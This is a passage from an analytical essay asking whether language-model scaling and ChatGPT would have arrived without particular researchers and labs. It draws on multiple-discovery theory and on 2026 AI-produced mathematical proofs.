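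One critic thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, no other leading laboratory had built its own system for RLHF. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. The critic was not persuaded, saying that Schulman was also partly motivated by safety and might have listened to an argument against doing it. They wanted examples from organisations that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced. This is a fair request, because what a like-minded colleague would have done is poor evidence of what strangers would have done.

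The disagreement narrowed when the two gave numerical estimates. The critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring general AI forward by a week or two. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

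Christiano also complained that people assign so much influence to causes such as ChatGPT, GPT-3 and Google's decisions that the shares add up to far more than the whole. He later conceded to the critic that when causes are independent, their variances add up (variance is the square of the typical deviation), but the deviations themselves do not. A hundred independent causes could each move investment by $10 billion either way and still produce a typical variation of only $100 billion in the total (100 × 10² = 100²), because many of their effects cancel out. So one product can have a large effect even when many other things matter as much.

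Christiano's estimate of weeks is compatible with Ellen's estimate of years because Ellen is estimating how much sooner a product like ChatGPT appeared, while Christiano is estimating how much sooner AI will become powerful enough to transform society. Christiano thinks that getting such a product earlier brings transformative AI forward by less time. If today's AI looked a year more advanced, he estimates, the whole path would shorten by only about half a year. Building larger chip supplies, training new researchers and developing products all take time, and impressive models speed up this work only partly. In his example, if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, the field might have reached its 2023 level in 2018, five years early.

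Christiano adds that time is worth more close to the arrival of dangerous AI, because researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. If a later year is worth two earlier ones, there is no net loss in losing a year now and getting half a year back later. He thinks faster progress was probably good on balance until around GPT-3 and has probably been harmful since.

The half-year figure is a judgement based on little data. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, told Christiano that large advances had not slowed later ones in a small, unpublished set of historical cases. If the same is true of AI, an advance that puts the field a year ahead now will keep it a full year ahead.

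Christiano does not extend his defence of RLHF to scaling. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, somebody argued that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference. He replied that one could say the same of scaling up language models, and that "doing things sooner matters a lot". He also said that the big argument against safety researchers concerned their part in training language models, not RLHF. His estimate of a few days therefore does not apply to the scaling work by Amodei's group.

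### Research is not an efficient market

Staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, objected to this style of argument. They pointed out that a market becomes efficient, with every bargain already taken, only when many well-informed people compete hard. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and they felt little commercial pressure. A technique that looks obvious to a safety researcher may have occurred to hardly anyone else.

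Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. They say that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the technique for several years before the laboratories adopted it. Christiano doubts this. He says that people inside laboratories had often discussed the idea, and that it spread once models became good enough to benefit from it. If he is right, the delay is not evidence that the laboratories missed an opportunity, because the technique would not have worked on earlier models.

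Conjecture also argued that small early gains compound into large later ones. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that this doesn't happen under Conjecture's own model of exponential growth. If capability grows as C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ and a discovery suddenly multiplies it by *m*, every later milestone arrives earlier by the same interval, ln(*m*)/*k*. For example, if capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 5 percent, each later milestone comes about 26 days early, whether it was due in two years or in twenty. Shah is right about the mathematics, and Conjecture said that its graph was only an illustration.

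However, the calculation holds only if everyone else was already scaling up in the same way. Conjecture's better point is that they might not have been. Its staff think GPT-2 and GPT-3 committed the field to single, very large, general language models, when it could have continued with smaller specialised networks or hand-written symbolic rules. If they are right, Amodei's group helped choose the field's direction, and its effect could be much larger than a few days or weeks.

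### Who would have done it instead

Scaling would have come soon anyway only if someone else was close behind who had the money and computers, was willing to use them on one language model, and was independent of the people whose influence is in question.

The number of people who might have pursued scaling anyway depends on who is removed from the history. Without Amodei's group, Sutskever and Radford would still have been at OpenAI. Christiano points out that ordinary researchers working on language at Google introduced the transformer, and that Radford's work on training it to generate text had no connection with safety. This is good evidence that the field would have had its main ideas without the group. Without OpenAI, however, Sutskever and Radford might have been scattered among other employers, and the alternative history removes DeepMind and Legg as well. An estimate for one of these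 cases is weak evidence about the others.

In this case, as in multiple discovery generally, the independence of the people who might make the discovery matters as much as their number. Suppose three laboratories each have a one-in-three chance every year of deciding to train a giant language model. If they decide separately, the chance that all three are still holding back after three years is under 3 percent. If they share the same doubts and would change their minds together, it is about 30 percent. Moravec, Legg, Sutskever and Sutton all had reasons to take scale seriously, but only some of them were anywhere near a large budget. Dean was, and he was confident before OpenAI existed that large networks could recognise things in a tenth of a second with enough training data. But giving half a company's computers to a program that predicts the next word would have required a much stronger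 belief in scale.

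## The view that conviction and money were scarce, not knowledge

In 2020 Branwen argued that OpenAI had this stronger belief and its rivals did not. Anyone could read the published measurements, and several companies could afford the computers, but hardly any would risk a laboratory on the result. If that is right, the people most responsible for scaling are those who decided to try it and those who paid for it.

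### Branwen's argument

Soon after GPT-3 came out, Branwen asked whether Google had something similar on the way. He thought Google's two AI laboratories at the time, Google Brain and DeepMind, both had the people, hardware and budget. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the computation for GPT-3 at only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go.

He attributed their inaction to their beliefs. In his view, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea. It might try an unusually large model, but mostly because it expected to use the results in Google Translate.

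DeepMind cared more about general intelligence and knew that it would take a great deal of computation, but wanted the computation mainly for finding the right algorithms. Branwen calls this the "weak scaling hypothesis". As he describes it, DeepMind expected to copy a mammal's brain module by module, inventing and refining each part before putting them together. The parts could be huge, and a program as intelligent as a rat would mostly need to be made larger to become as intelligent as a person, but researchers would still have to invent the parts. When DeepMind found a design that scaled, as it had with Go, it spent freely. Otherwise it could take its time, since Google would keep funding it and a complicated artificial brain would be hard for anyone else to copy.

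OpenAI had much less money and far fewer staff. Branwen compares its strategy to that of a start-up that bets on an important truth others have missed. OpenAI bet that simple learning methods, applied to large and simple networks, would produce programs impressive enough to attract money for even larger ones. He thought rivals could copy this fairly easily, but that they lacked "the courage of their convictions" and would not admit their mistake until it was too late. Five months after GPT-3, he could find no conventional model from anyone else more than a tenth of its size.

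Branwen also mentions that OpenAI had little to lose. It could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so without the bet it would have been an also-ran anyway. This makes OpenAI's boldness look less exceptional. A lab with little to lose may gamble on an idea that a more secure lab would not, even if both think it equally likely to work. Amodei remembers that in 2019 he gave OpenAI's bet only even odds.

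Google could have justified the experiment even if success was very unlikely. In the discussion of Branwen's argument, someone asked whether there was at least a 30 percent chance that Google was right and larger models would not repay their cost. Someone else replied that a 70 percent chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology was easily worth a billion dollars. On those figures, even a 1 percent chance would be worth $10 billion, about 2,000 times the roughly $5 million that *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives as the cost of training GPT-3. Google's leaders must have thought the chance was near zero, assumed they could catch up later, or never done the calculation.

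Knowledge may also have been scarcer than this view implies. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen said in 2024 that many people who discussed AI in 2020 did not know about Baidu's scaling results from 2017. The paper had no immediate use, and researchers were busy talking about other things. Many people also mistakenly believed, as he once had, that algorithms mattered more than computation. He partly blames scientific papers, which give a neat account of where an idea came from and leave out the trial and error. Researchers who succeeded by running many experiments read these accounts and conclude that other laboratories succeed through deep thought.

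### How quickly the rivals changed their minds

Branwen had predicted that rivals would not admit their mistake, but this soon looked wrong. According to a later comment in the same thread, written after Google had trained its large language model PaLM, DeepMind and Google Brain had "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020. DeepMind had changed fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. Both now employed enthusiasts for scaling. The comment suggested that management was a bigger obstacle than disbelief, because the two laboratories seemed unable to release products and researchers kept leaving for start-ups.

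This supports half of the original argument. The rivals had the means, since they built very large models once they chose to. But they were much more willing to change course than Branwen had thought. If a single impressive result could convert DeepMind fairly quickly, then conviction was scarce but easy to produce, and an impressive result from another laboratory might have produced it too. However, the change came after GPT-3, so it is poor evidence of what DeepMind and Google would have done without GPT-3.

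In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Branwen still worried that the wrong person in the wrong job could prevent the next big model. He wrote that most researchers had no interest in scaling and many were hostile to it. But he didn't think such delays would matter very much, because the field could catch up later as long as hardware kept improving. So even on his account, removing a believer might change the 2020s a good deal without changing the 2030s much.

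### Hao's case that only OpenAI could have done it

Karen Hao, whose history of OpenAI supplied much of Ellen's evidence, makes a stronger claim about money. In early 2023 a Chinese AI researcher told her that what OpenAI did could have happened only in Silicon Valley. China had researchers just as good, but no team there would have got $1 billion, let alone ten times that, without explaining exactly what the technology would look like and what it would be used for. Chinese companies and investors began to fund giant models eagerly only after ChatGPT had shown them a way to earn the money back.

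Hao came to think this was true of Silicon Valley too. Nobody else there put unlimited money into scaling before ChatGPT, and she attributes OpenAI's willingness to a combination of its billionaire backers, its unusual ideology, and Altman's drive, contacts and talent for raising money.

The Chinese comparison is useful because it holds talent roughly constant and varies the funding. But the explanation comes from one researcher, and it doesn't fit Google well. Google didn't need someone like Altman to persuade outside investors, because a few executives could have approved the project out of existing funds.

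Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged his division at Google to pool the computing power of its separate language and image projects and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the suggestion until ChatGPT alarmed them. At Facebook, researchers asked for the resources to build large language models, failed to persuade their managers, and pieced together what computing they could. Both companies therefore had people who believed in scaling, but unlike at OpenAI, those people did not control the budget.

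Hao's "not until ChatGPT" is too strong if it refers to large models, because Google had already trained PaLM, which was bigger than GPT-3. It is more plausible if it refers to the far larger sums that came later. GPT-3 seems to have persuaded many heads of research, and ChatGPT persuaded the executives above them only later.

Every historical event also has a unique combination of causes, and listing what was unusual about OpenAI does not prove that each feature was necessary. A rich company run by one person who believed in scaling might have done the same without the billionaires or the fundraising.

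### How rare the belief was

The best evidence on how many researchers believed in scaling is a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. One statement was that scaling up established techniques with the computing and data that could exist this century would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field.

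Only 17 percent of those who took a side agreed. Respondents had guessed 47 percent on average, their largest error on any question in the survey. They guessed well on other subjects. For example, they predicted that 49 percent would say yes when asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language, and 51 percent did.

The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3. It offered four answers from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral option. People could also say that a question was badly posed or that they knew too little to answer. For the guesses, they chose one of five ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. Of the 480 people who finished, Michael and colleagues counted only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These were about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. Nearly three-quarters were academics,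 more than half were in the United States, and many had heard about the survey on Twitter.

This result supports the view that conviction was scarce, because the respondents knew about scaling and didn't believe in it. They had plainly heard of the idea, since they thought nearly half their colleagues accepted it, and 72 percent said the field already focused too much on scale. Branwen appears to have been right when he complained, in the month the survey opened, that sceptics felt like a powerless minority because they now saw any believers at all.

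But the statement was extreme. People can doubt that scaling will solve every important problem and still think a bigger model is worth paying for, and 57 percent agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards general intelligence. If the sample were representative, which it probably wasn't, the 17 percent who agreed with the extreme statement would amount to more than a thousand of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. Just one of them with a large enough budget could build the model. We can't tell from the survey how many believed this in 2019, when the decision about GPT-3 was still open, though GPT-3 probably didn't make the belief rarer.

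Researchers have stayed sceptical since then, though later surveys worded the question differently. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats whether scaling is enough as a central disagreement among experts. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Stanford study that concluded in November that scaling was reaching its limits.

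Progress has been faster than the sceptics' answers suggest. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, though they did better than the general public or forecasters with strong records in geopolitics. Training ever larger models was one of four sources of progress Todd had expected to keep working, and all four have. Since the others include reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before they answer, a sceptic can still say plain scaling was not enough. That argument influences budgets much less than it did in 2019, because Google and Meta no longer need convincing that large models are worth building.

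### Who gets the credit if conviction was scarce

On this view, Kaplan and McCandlish, who made the measurements, deserve less of the credit or blame than the people who acted on the results. Sutskever's share rises because he had believed in large networks for years and said that conviction was the missing piece. The same is true of Altman, who raised the money, Brockman, who backed the plan, and Microsoft, which supplied the money and the machines. Amodei keeps a large share, more for insisting on using all 10,000 chips for one model than for any discovery his teams made. His safety motive matters mainly because it helps explain why he pushed so hard for that.

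However, measurement and conviction are hard to separate this neatly. Anthropic has written that the scaling laws partly justified the effort to train GPT-3. If the measurements helped convince the people who decided to train it, the researchers who took those measurements are responsible for some of the conviction too. Microsoft's executives, by contrast, only had to believe that OpenAI was a good investment, which is a much weaker belief than the scaling hypothesis.

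### Scaling as a secret

If the evidence was public but few people believed it, those who convinced the rest may bear more responsibility than those who discovered it. After ChatGPT came out, one critic called the scaling hypothesis a secret in the investor Peter Thiel's sense, an important truth that few people accept even though nobody is hiding it. The critic argued that while the secret lasted, it was extremely risky and unethical to do anything that might convince more people. The critic allowed that people inside OpenAI might have thought the secret was obvious, or that OpenAI would give it away whatever they did.

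This worry had already come up in 2020, about Branwen's own argument. One reader was unsure that it should get much attention, since it was in effect a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with OpenAI. Another replied that technology executives hardly needed an essay to wonder why a competitor had something they lacked. This reader was puzzled instead by OpenAI's decision to offer outsiders access to GPT-3, which was much more compelling evidence than the essay. A third pointed out that carmakers could have decided to switch to electric cars at any time in the previous fifteen years but had been very slow to do so.

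The order of events suggests that using the models persuaded more people than reading about them. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, researchers mostly scoffed at the GPT-3 paper when it appeared. Opinion changed over the next six months, as OpenAI let outsiders try the model and people saw what it wrote. ChatGPT had a much bigger effect, which Branwen thinks nobody foresaw, even at OpenAI. He had predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and he now calls this his most important mistake.

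If revealing the secret was the harmful act, the decisions to release GPT-3 and ChatGPT probably did more harm than the published equations. Altman had a larger part in those decisions than Amodei did. Amodei and others had complained to the board about how GPT-3's release was handled, and they left OpenAI before ChatGPT came out. This is only a partial defence of the group, because they had wanted GPT-3 built at a company that needed money and would find it hard to keep such a model to itself.

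### Conviction as a multiple

The argument that conviction was scarce assumes that few other people would have come to believe in scaling in time. But people can reach a conviction independently, just as they can a discovery. Sutskever and Amodei had reached similar beliefs by different routes before they worked together, so OpenAI would still have had a believer in scaling if it had lost one of them.

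The evidence of independence is weaker outside OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI in favour of scaling up language models. Hao reports that DeepMind then put more resources into this because of GPT-3. DeepMind therefore got its conviction from a competitor. Dean had been confident in large networks for years, but his proposal for one giant model also came after GPT-3.

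People need less conviction when computing is cheaper. In the 2020 debate over whether companies would scale up without believing the hypothesis, someone proposed that a group can do this kind of research only if its resources multiplied by its fanaticism exceed some threshold. The example was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Many organisations could have afforded such a network years earlier, but none was fanatical enough, so the field had to wait until a graduate student could train one on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

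As an invented example, suppose a giant model costs $10 million to train. A laboratory with a $20 million computing budget can start at once if it is willing to spend half of it on one model. A rival with the same budget that will risk only an eighth has $2.5 million to spend. If the cost of training the model halves every two years, the rival must wait four years, so the first laboratory's greater conviction brings the model forward by four years. A company with a $200 million budget can start at once by risking 5 percent.

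Google was much more like the last of these. Falling prices could eventually have brought in poorer or more cautious laboratories, but Google could already afford the experiment and needed a reason to run it. Its own researchers might have supplied one. They trained T5 in 2019 and, as one participant in the thread on Branwen's argument noted, concluded from it that size was a key part of progress. Google's leaders had less than a year to act on this before GPT-3 appeared.

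## What multiple discovery shows about inevitability

If Newton had died in childhood, Leibniz would still have worked out calculus. The history of science contains many such cases, and people who think scaling would have come anyway can cite them. Many people have also discovered the pattern itself independently. Merton (1963), the sociologist whose work is the basis for most later studies of the subject, wrote that scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed it out over the previous century and a half.

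A confirmed twin is strong evidence about one discovery. It is much weaker evidence about discoveries in general, including those with no known twin.

### From a list of cases to a theory

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, with names and dates drawn from histories of science and technology. Four people observed sunspots in 1611, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented the telephone in 1876.

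Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention needs able people and a culture that already contains its parts. Inborn ability changes little from century to century, so they attributed changes in the rate of invention to the culture. Nobody could build a steamboat before there were steam engines, but once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to combine them. Ogburn and Thomas called such inventions highly probable but did not claim they were certain.

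In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, Ogburn (1923) compared the growth of culture to compound interest, because each invention adds to the stock from which people make the next. This could be so because ten existing ideas can form 45 pairs, while twenty can form 190. But Ogburn also thought that vested interests and the difficulty of spreading new ideas could hold change back. The parts of an invention may therefore be available long before anyone puts them together. S. C. Gilfillan, another early student of invention, found in 1935 that the inventions he examined had taken an average of 176 years to get from the first idea to a working machine or patent.

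A more basic limitation is that the list of 148 leaves out every discovery that only one person made, so it can't show what share of discoveries were multiples. The 148 would be most of the total if there had been 200 important discoveries, but under one percent if there had been 20,000.

Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, tries to account for these missing cases. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposes that all discoveries are in principle multiples and calls singletons, discoveries made only once, "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". He argues that many apparent singletons are forestalled multiples. Some scientists read that a rival has finished the same work, drop the project and never mention it in print. Others leave their results unpublished, as the physicist Henry Cavendish did with many of his,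 and later scientists rediscover them.

Merton also pointed to how scientists behave. They rush to publish and used to leave sealed, dated notes with academies, which would make little sense unless they thought somebody else was close to the same discovery.

This is good evidence that the historical record undercounts multiples, but it does not establish that every discovery is one. If a singleton always counts as a multiple that somebody prevented, no singleton could be evidence against the theory. The useful cases are those in which a particular person can be shown to have been close to the same result. For scaling, that would mean a laboratory that was already planning its own giant language model before it heard about GPT-3.

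Merton still thought exceptional people were important. He examined some 400 papers and addresses by the physicist Lord Kelvin and found at least 32 discoveries that Kelvin had learned others also made. Kelvin was not needed for any one of these discoveries, but it took 30 other scientists, some famous and some now obscure, to make them all. He thought a genius does the work of many less gifted people.

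Delays can add up when one researcher contributes several advances to AI. Suppose a researcher makes ten, each of which somebody else would have made two years later. If the advances are unrelated, the researcher's absence delays each by two years. If each depends on the one before, and nobody else can start a step until the previous one is finished, the last could arrive as much as twenty years late. Amodei's group worked on human feedback, the scaling laws, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and some of this work built on other parts of it. Finding a likely replacement for each step separately would not show that the whole sequence would have happened on time.

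### What chance predicts

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simpler explanation for multiples. If 1,000 blindfolded men reach into a tree with 1,000 apples and each grabs one at random, some will grab the same apple, and about 368 apples will be left untouched. Discoveries might work the same way. When many people try many things, each with a small chance of success, two of them will sometimes make the same discovery.

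The Poisson distribution describes this kind of process. If a possible discovery has *m* discoverers on average, the probability that it has exactly *k* is

P(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ*m*ᵏ / *k*!

In Price's apple example, *m* is 1. A list of multiples leaves out discoveries with one discoverer or none, but the rest are enough to estimate *m*. The formula gives e⁻ᵐ*m*²/2 for two discoverers and e⁻ᵐ*m*³/6 for three, so the ratio of triplets to doublets should be *m*/3. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiples, of which 179 were doublets and 51 triplets. Since 51/179 is about 0.285, *m* is about 0.85. The table compares their counts with a Poisson distribution with this mean and the same number of doublets.

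| Discoverers | Predicted by the model | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | |
| 1 | 419 | |
| 2 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 11 | 17 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.3 | 11 |

In this model, one person's success does not affect anyone else's chance of making the same discovery, so for any given discoverer, the number of other discoverers also follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*. The chance that at least one other person would have made the discovery is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁸⁵, or about 57 percent.

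Of the 662 discoveries that somebody makes in the table, only 243, or 37 percent, have more than one discoverer. That is the chance that a discovery had a second discoverer if we know only that it happened. The 57 percent is the chance that a discoverer shared the discovery with someone else, if we pick the discoverer without regard to whether the discovery was a multiple. It is higher because each multiple has more discoverers to pick from.

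Neither figure is close to inevitability. A 95 percent chance that somebody else would make a given discovery would require an *m* of about 3, which would produce as many triplets as doublets, but in Merton's data doublets outnumber triplets by three and a half to one. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who developed Price's idea in the 1970s and 1980s, collected 579 multiples, including 449 doublets and 104 triplets. His counts give an *m* of about 0.69 and a 50 percent chance of another discoverer.

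The model also predicts that nobody makes 43 percent of the possible discoveries in the period it covers. Somebody may make them later, but the formula doesn't predict when. By Simonton's account, only about a fifth of Merton's multiples fell within a single year, while about a third took a decade or more. A discovery still counts as a multiple if the second discoverer is ten years behind, but a ten-year delay would greatly change the history of AI.

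These percentages depend on assumptions that are at best roughly true. One is that all discoveries are equally difficult. The model predicts less than one case with six or more discoverers, but Merton counted eleven. Some discoveries were probably much easier than others, or historians grouped different discoveries together as one.

If difficulty varies, the ratio of triplets to doublets is misleading. Suppose that half of all discoveries are hard, with an *m* of 0.2, and half are easy, with an *m* of 1.5. The average is still 0.85, but the easy half would produce 94 percent of the doublets and nearly all the triplets, so the ratio would give an estimate of 1.42 for *m*. That estimate implies a 76 percent chance of another discoverer, but the chance for a hard discovery is only 18 percent. The model provides no way to determine whether training GPT-3 was a hard discovery or an easy one.

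The estimate also assumes that the records are equally complete for doublets and triplets. If historians had missed half of the doublets but none of the triplets, *m* would fall to 0.43 and the chance of another discoverer to 35 percent. Counting Merton's forestalled multiples, which are second discoveries that publication prevented, would raise the estimate. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that a model in which each discovery makes further ones less likely fits the records better than a model of simple chance.

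All this matters much less when a second discoverer is known, because the 57 percent is an estimate for cases in which nobody knows whether there was one. If Baidu's 2017 paper reported an independent discovery of what OpenAI reported in 2020, the chance that somebody else would find it was 100 percent, because somebody did. The argument is then about whether the two discoveries were the same.

### When two discoveries are the same

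Energy conservation, the principle that energy changes form but is never created or destroyed, appears on standard lists of multiple discoveries. In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), the historian Thomas Kuhn identified twelve people who grasped important parts of the idea within a few decades, most of them between 1830 and 1850. Four, Julius Mayer, James Joule, Ludwig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz, stated a general principle and applied it to measurements. Another four, including Sadi Carnot, believed that heat and work could be exchanged at a fixed rate, and they calculated that rate. The last four, including Michael Faraday, described electricity, heat and motion as forms of a single indestructible force.

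Kuhn found that hardly any two of the twelve pioneers said the same thing. Some cared about steam engines, others about physiology or the unity of nature. Their ideas became a single discovery only later, when physicists had the finished theory and could recognise its parts in earlier work. Kuhn explained the timing by things the pioneers had in common, such as new experiments that turned one kind of force into another, and an interest in engines. Having these causes in common does not mean that any of the twelve could have taken the place of any other.

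The same caution applies to scaling, which combines a measurement, a belief, a decision and a demonstration. A second person who made the measurement would be a replacement for Kaplan or McCandlish, but not necessarily for Amodei or Altman.

Natural selection is a clearer case of multiple discovery, with a similar complication. Charles Darwin had written more than two-thirds of a long book on the theory when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea in 1858. Their friends had papers by both men read at the Linnean Society in London, but almost nobody noticed, and the society's president later remarked that the year had produced no striking discovery. The theory became famous when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* the next year. Wallace could have replaced Darwin as the discoverer, but he might not have persuaded as many people as quickly.

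Jacob Schmookler, an economist who studied patents, made a related objection to Ogburn and Thomas in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He thought their list often treated a whole class of inventions as a single invention. Two people who each build "a steamboat" may have built very different machines, only one of which works well enough to pay for itself. The broader the description, the more multiples there are. A great many people discovered that a larger neural network does better, but far fewer discovered a fitted formula for how a laboratory should use its compute on a language model.

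Brannigan went further in *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981), arguing that a discovery is partly a status that other people confer afterwards. His best-known case is Gregor Mendel, whose experiments with peas now count as the discovery of genetics. Brannigan argued that Mendel and his first readers saw the experiments as a contribution to an existing debate about whether crossing plants could produce new species. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns both reported the ratios Mendel had found, and a quarrel over priority was likely. Crediting Mendel, who was dead, helped to settle it. On this account, part of what looks like a rediscovery after 35 years is a later interpretation of an older paper.

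Merton called the extreme form of this mistake adumbrationism, the practice of hunting for earlier versions of an idea and treating the faintest resemblance as identity. He liked to quote the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote that "everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it". Merton accepted that real anticipations exist, but he criticized people who find the new idea in an old text only because they already know what to look for.

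Scaling is easy to read into earlier work because its central idea can be put so loosely. "More computing will bring more intelligence" is an old thought, and someone who knows about GPT-3 can find it in Moravec's forecasts or in Legg's. A fair test is whether someone reading the earlier work at the time, without knowing what followed, would have had a reason to train a giant language model. Legg's forecast fails this test because it left the right algorithms still to be found.

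### Twins and races

Later researchers have found ways to identify multiples without relying on historians' lists. When two teams publish the same finding at about the same time, later authors tend to cite the two papers side by side. *Idea Twins* (2020), by the innovation researcher Michaël Bikard, describes a method that searches the scientific literature for such pairs. The specialists who cite the papers decide what counts as the same discovery, soon after the event. This avoids much of the hindsight in Ogburn and Thomas's list, though the method can only find discoveries that both teams published.

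Bikard's *Made in Academia* (2018) used twins of this kind to compare academic and industry papers reporting the same discovery. Inventors were 23 percent less likely to cite the academic paper in their patents than its industry twin. Since the discovery was the same, the difference probably reflects where inventors look and whom they trust. Many people who might use a discovery can therefore miss its twin.

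In *Scooped!*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured how much scientists lose by coming second, using the Protein Data Bank, an archive of three-dimensional protein structures. Biologists deposit a structure there before they publish, and the archive keeps it confidential until the paper is out. If two teams deposit the same protein before either structure becomes public, the dates are good evidence that neither copied the other's result. Hill and Stein compared the teams that came first with the teams they scooped.

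Teams that lost the race to find a protein structure were 2.5 percent less likely to publish and 18 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. They also received about 20 percent fewer citations. The winner therefore doesn't get all the credit, and structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected the penalty to be larger. Proteins lend themselves to multiple discovery because teams can agree in advance on which structures are worth finding, whereas a laboratory deciding whether to build a giant language model in 2019 had no such list of targets.

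### Why famous names are a poor guide

The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980 that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this Stigler's law of eponymy and said that Merton had discovered it, so the law applies to itself. The bell curve, for example, is often called Gaussian after Carl Friedrich Gauss, but Abraham de Moivre published a version in 1733, more than forty years before Gauss was born.

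Working scientists, who are rarely historians, choose most of these names long after the discovery. They tend to pick someone whose work they know and admire. An eponym is therefore weak evidence of who made a discovery first. It may be better evidence of influence, since the person whose name survives is often the one who convinced everyone else.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton argued that eminent scientists get more recognition than obscure ones for comparable work. He took the name from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. His evidence included diaries, letters and notebooks, and Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. Years later Merton, the more famous of the two, acknowledged that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that the paper should have carried both their names.

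The effect could distort memories of GPT-3. People who look back at 2020 are likely to notice Amodei, now a famous chief executive, before the engineers who made the training run work. It can distort blame in the same way. Amodei's reputation may still be deserved, since there is separate evidence that he led the work, but the reputation adds little to that evidence.

### Two proofs on one day

A recent multiple discovery comes from the laboratories whose history is in dispute. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, about four hours after Anthropic's according to 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

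The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that there are fast ways to compute the determinant using only addition and multiplication. The new theorem establishes that there are none for the permanent. For a table with *n* rows, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a multiple of (log *n*)⁴ᐟ³. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker result of the same form, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, according to Aaronson in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

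Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar on a first reading. Both papers compress the problem and finish with diagonalisation, an old method for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. But 张 reports that the proofs differ in some key steps. The similarity is weak evidence of copying anyway, since two models that have learned from much the same mathematical literature may well use the same techniques.

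OpenAI's weaker bound is some evidence against copying. If OpenAI had reworked Anthropic's paper during those four hours, it could have kept the stronger result. It seems more likely that OpenAI already had a proof, or most of one, and decided to publish when Anthropic did. In that case, the four-hour gap reflects when the companies chose to publish and is little evidence of when either model found the answer.

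A laboratory can also be influenced without copying anything. OpenAI would have learned from a rumour of a rival's success that the problem was within reach, as Wiener argued about the atomic bomb. The companies also seem to choose the same targets. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both companies announced on October 26 that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Two such coincidences in a month suggest that each company watches the other closely. The Czech news site Root.cz calls the VP ≠ VNP proofs independently developed (miho's report gives the same date for both), which is probably right about the proofs themselves. Dated internal records, like the deposits in the Protein Data Bank, would be much better evidence.

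Near-simultaneous results can also be connected. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted related results with Levent Alpöge, along with an account of his dealings with OpenAI. So the two sides had been in contact before either announcement.

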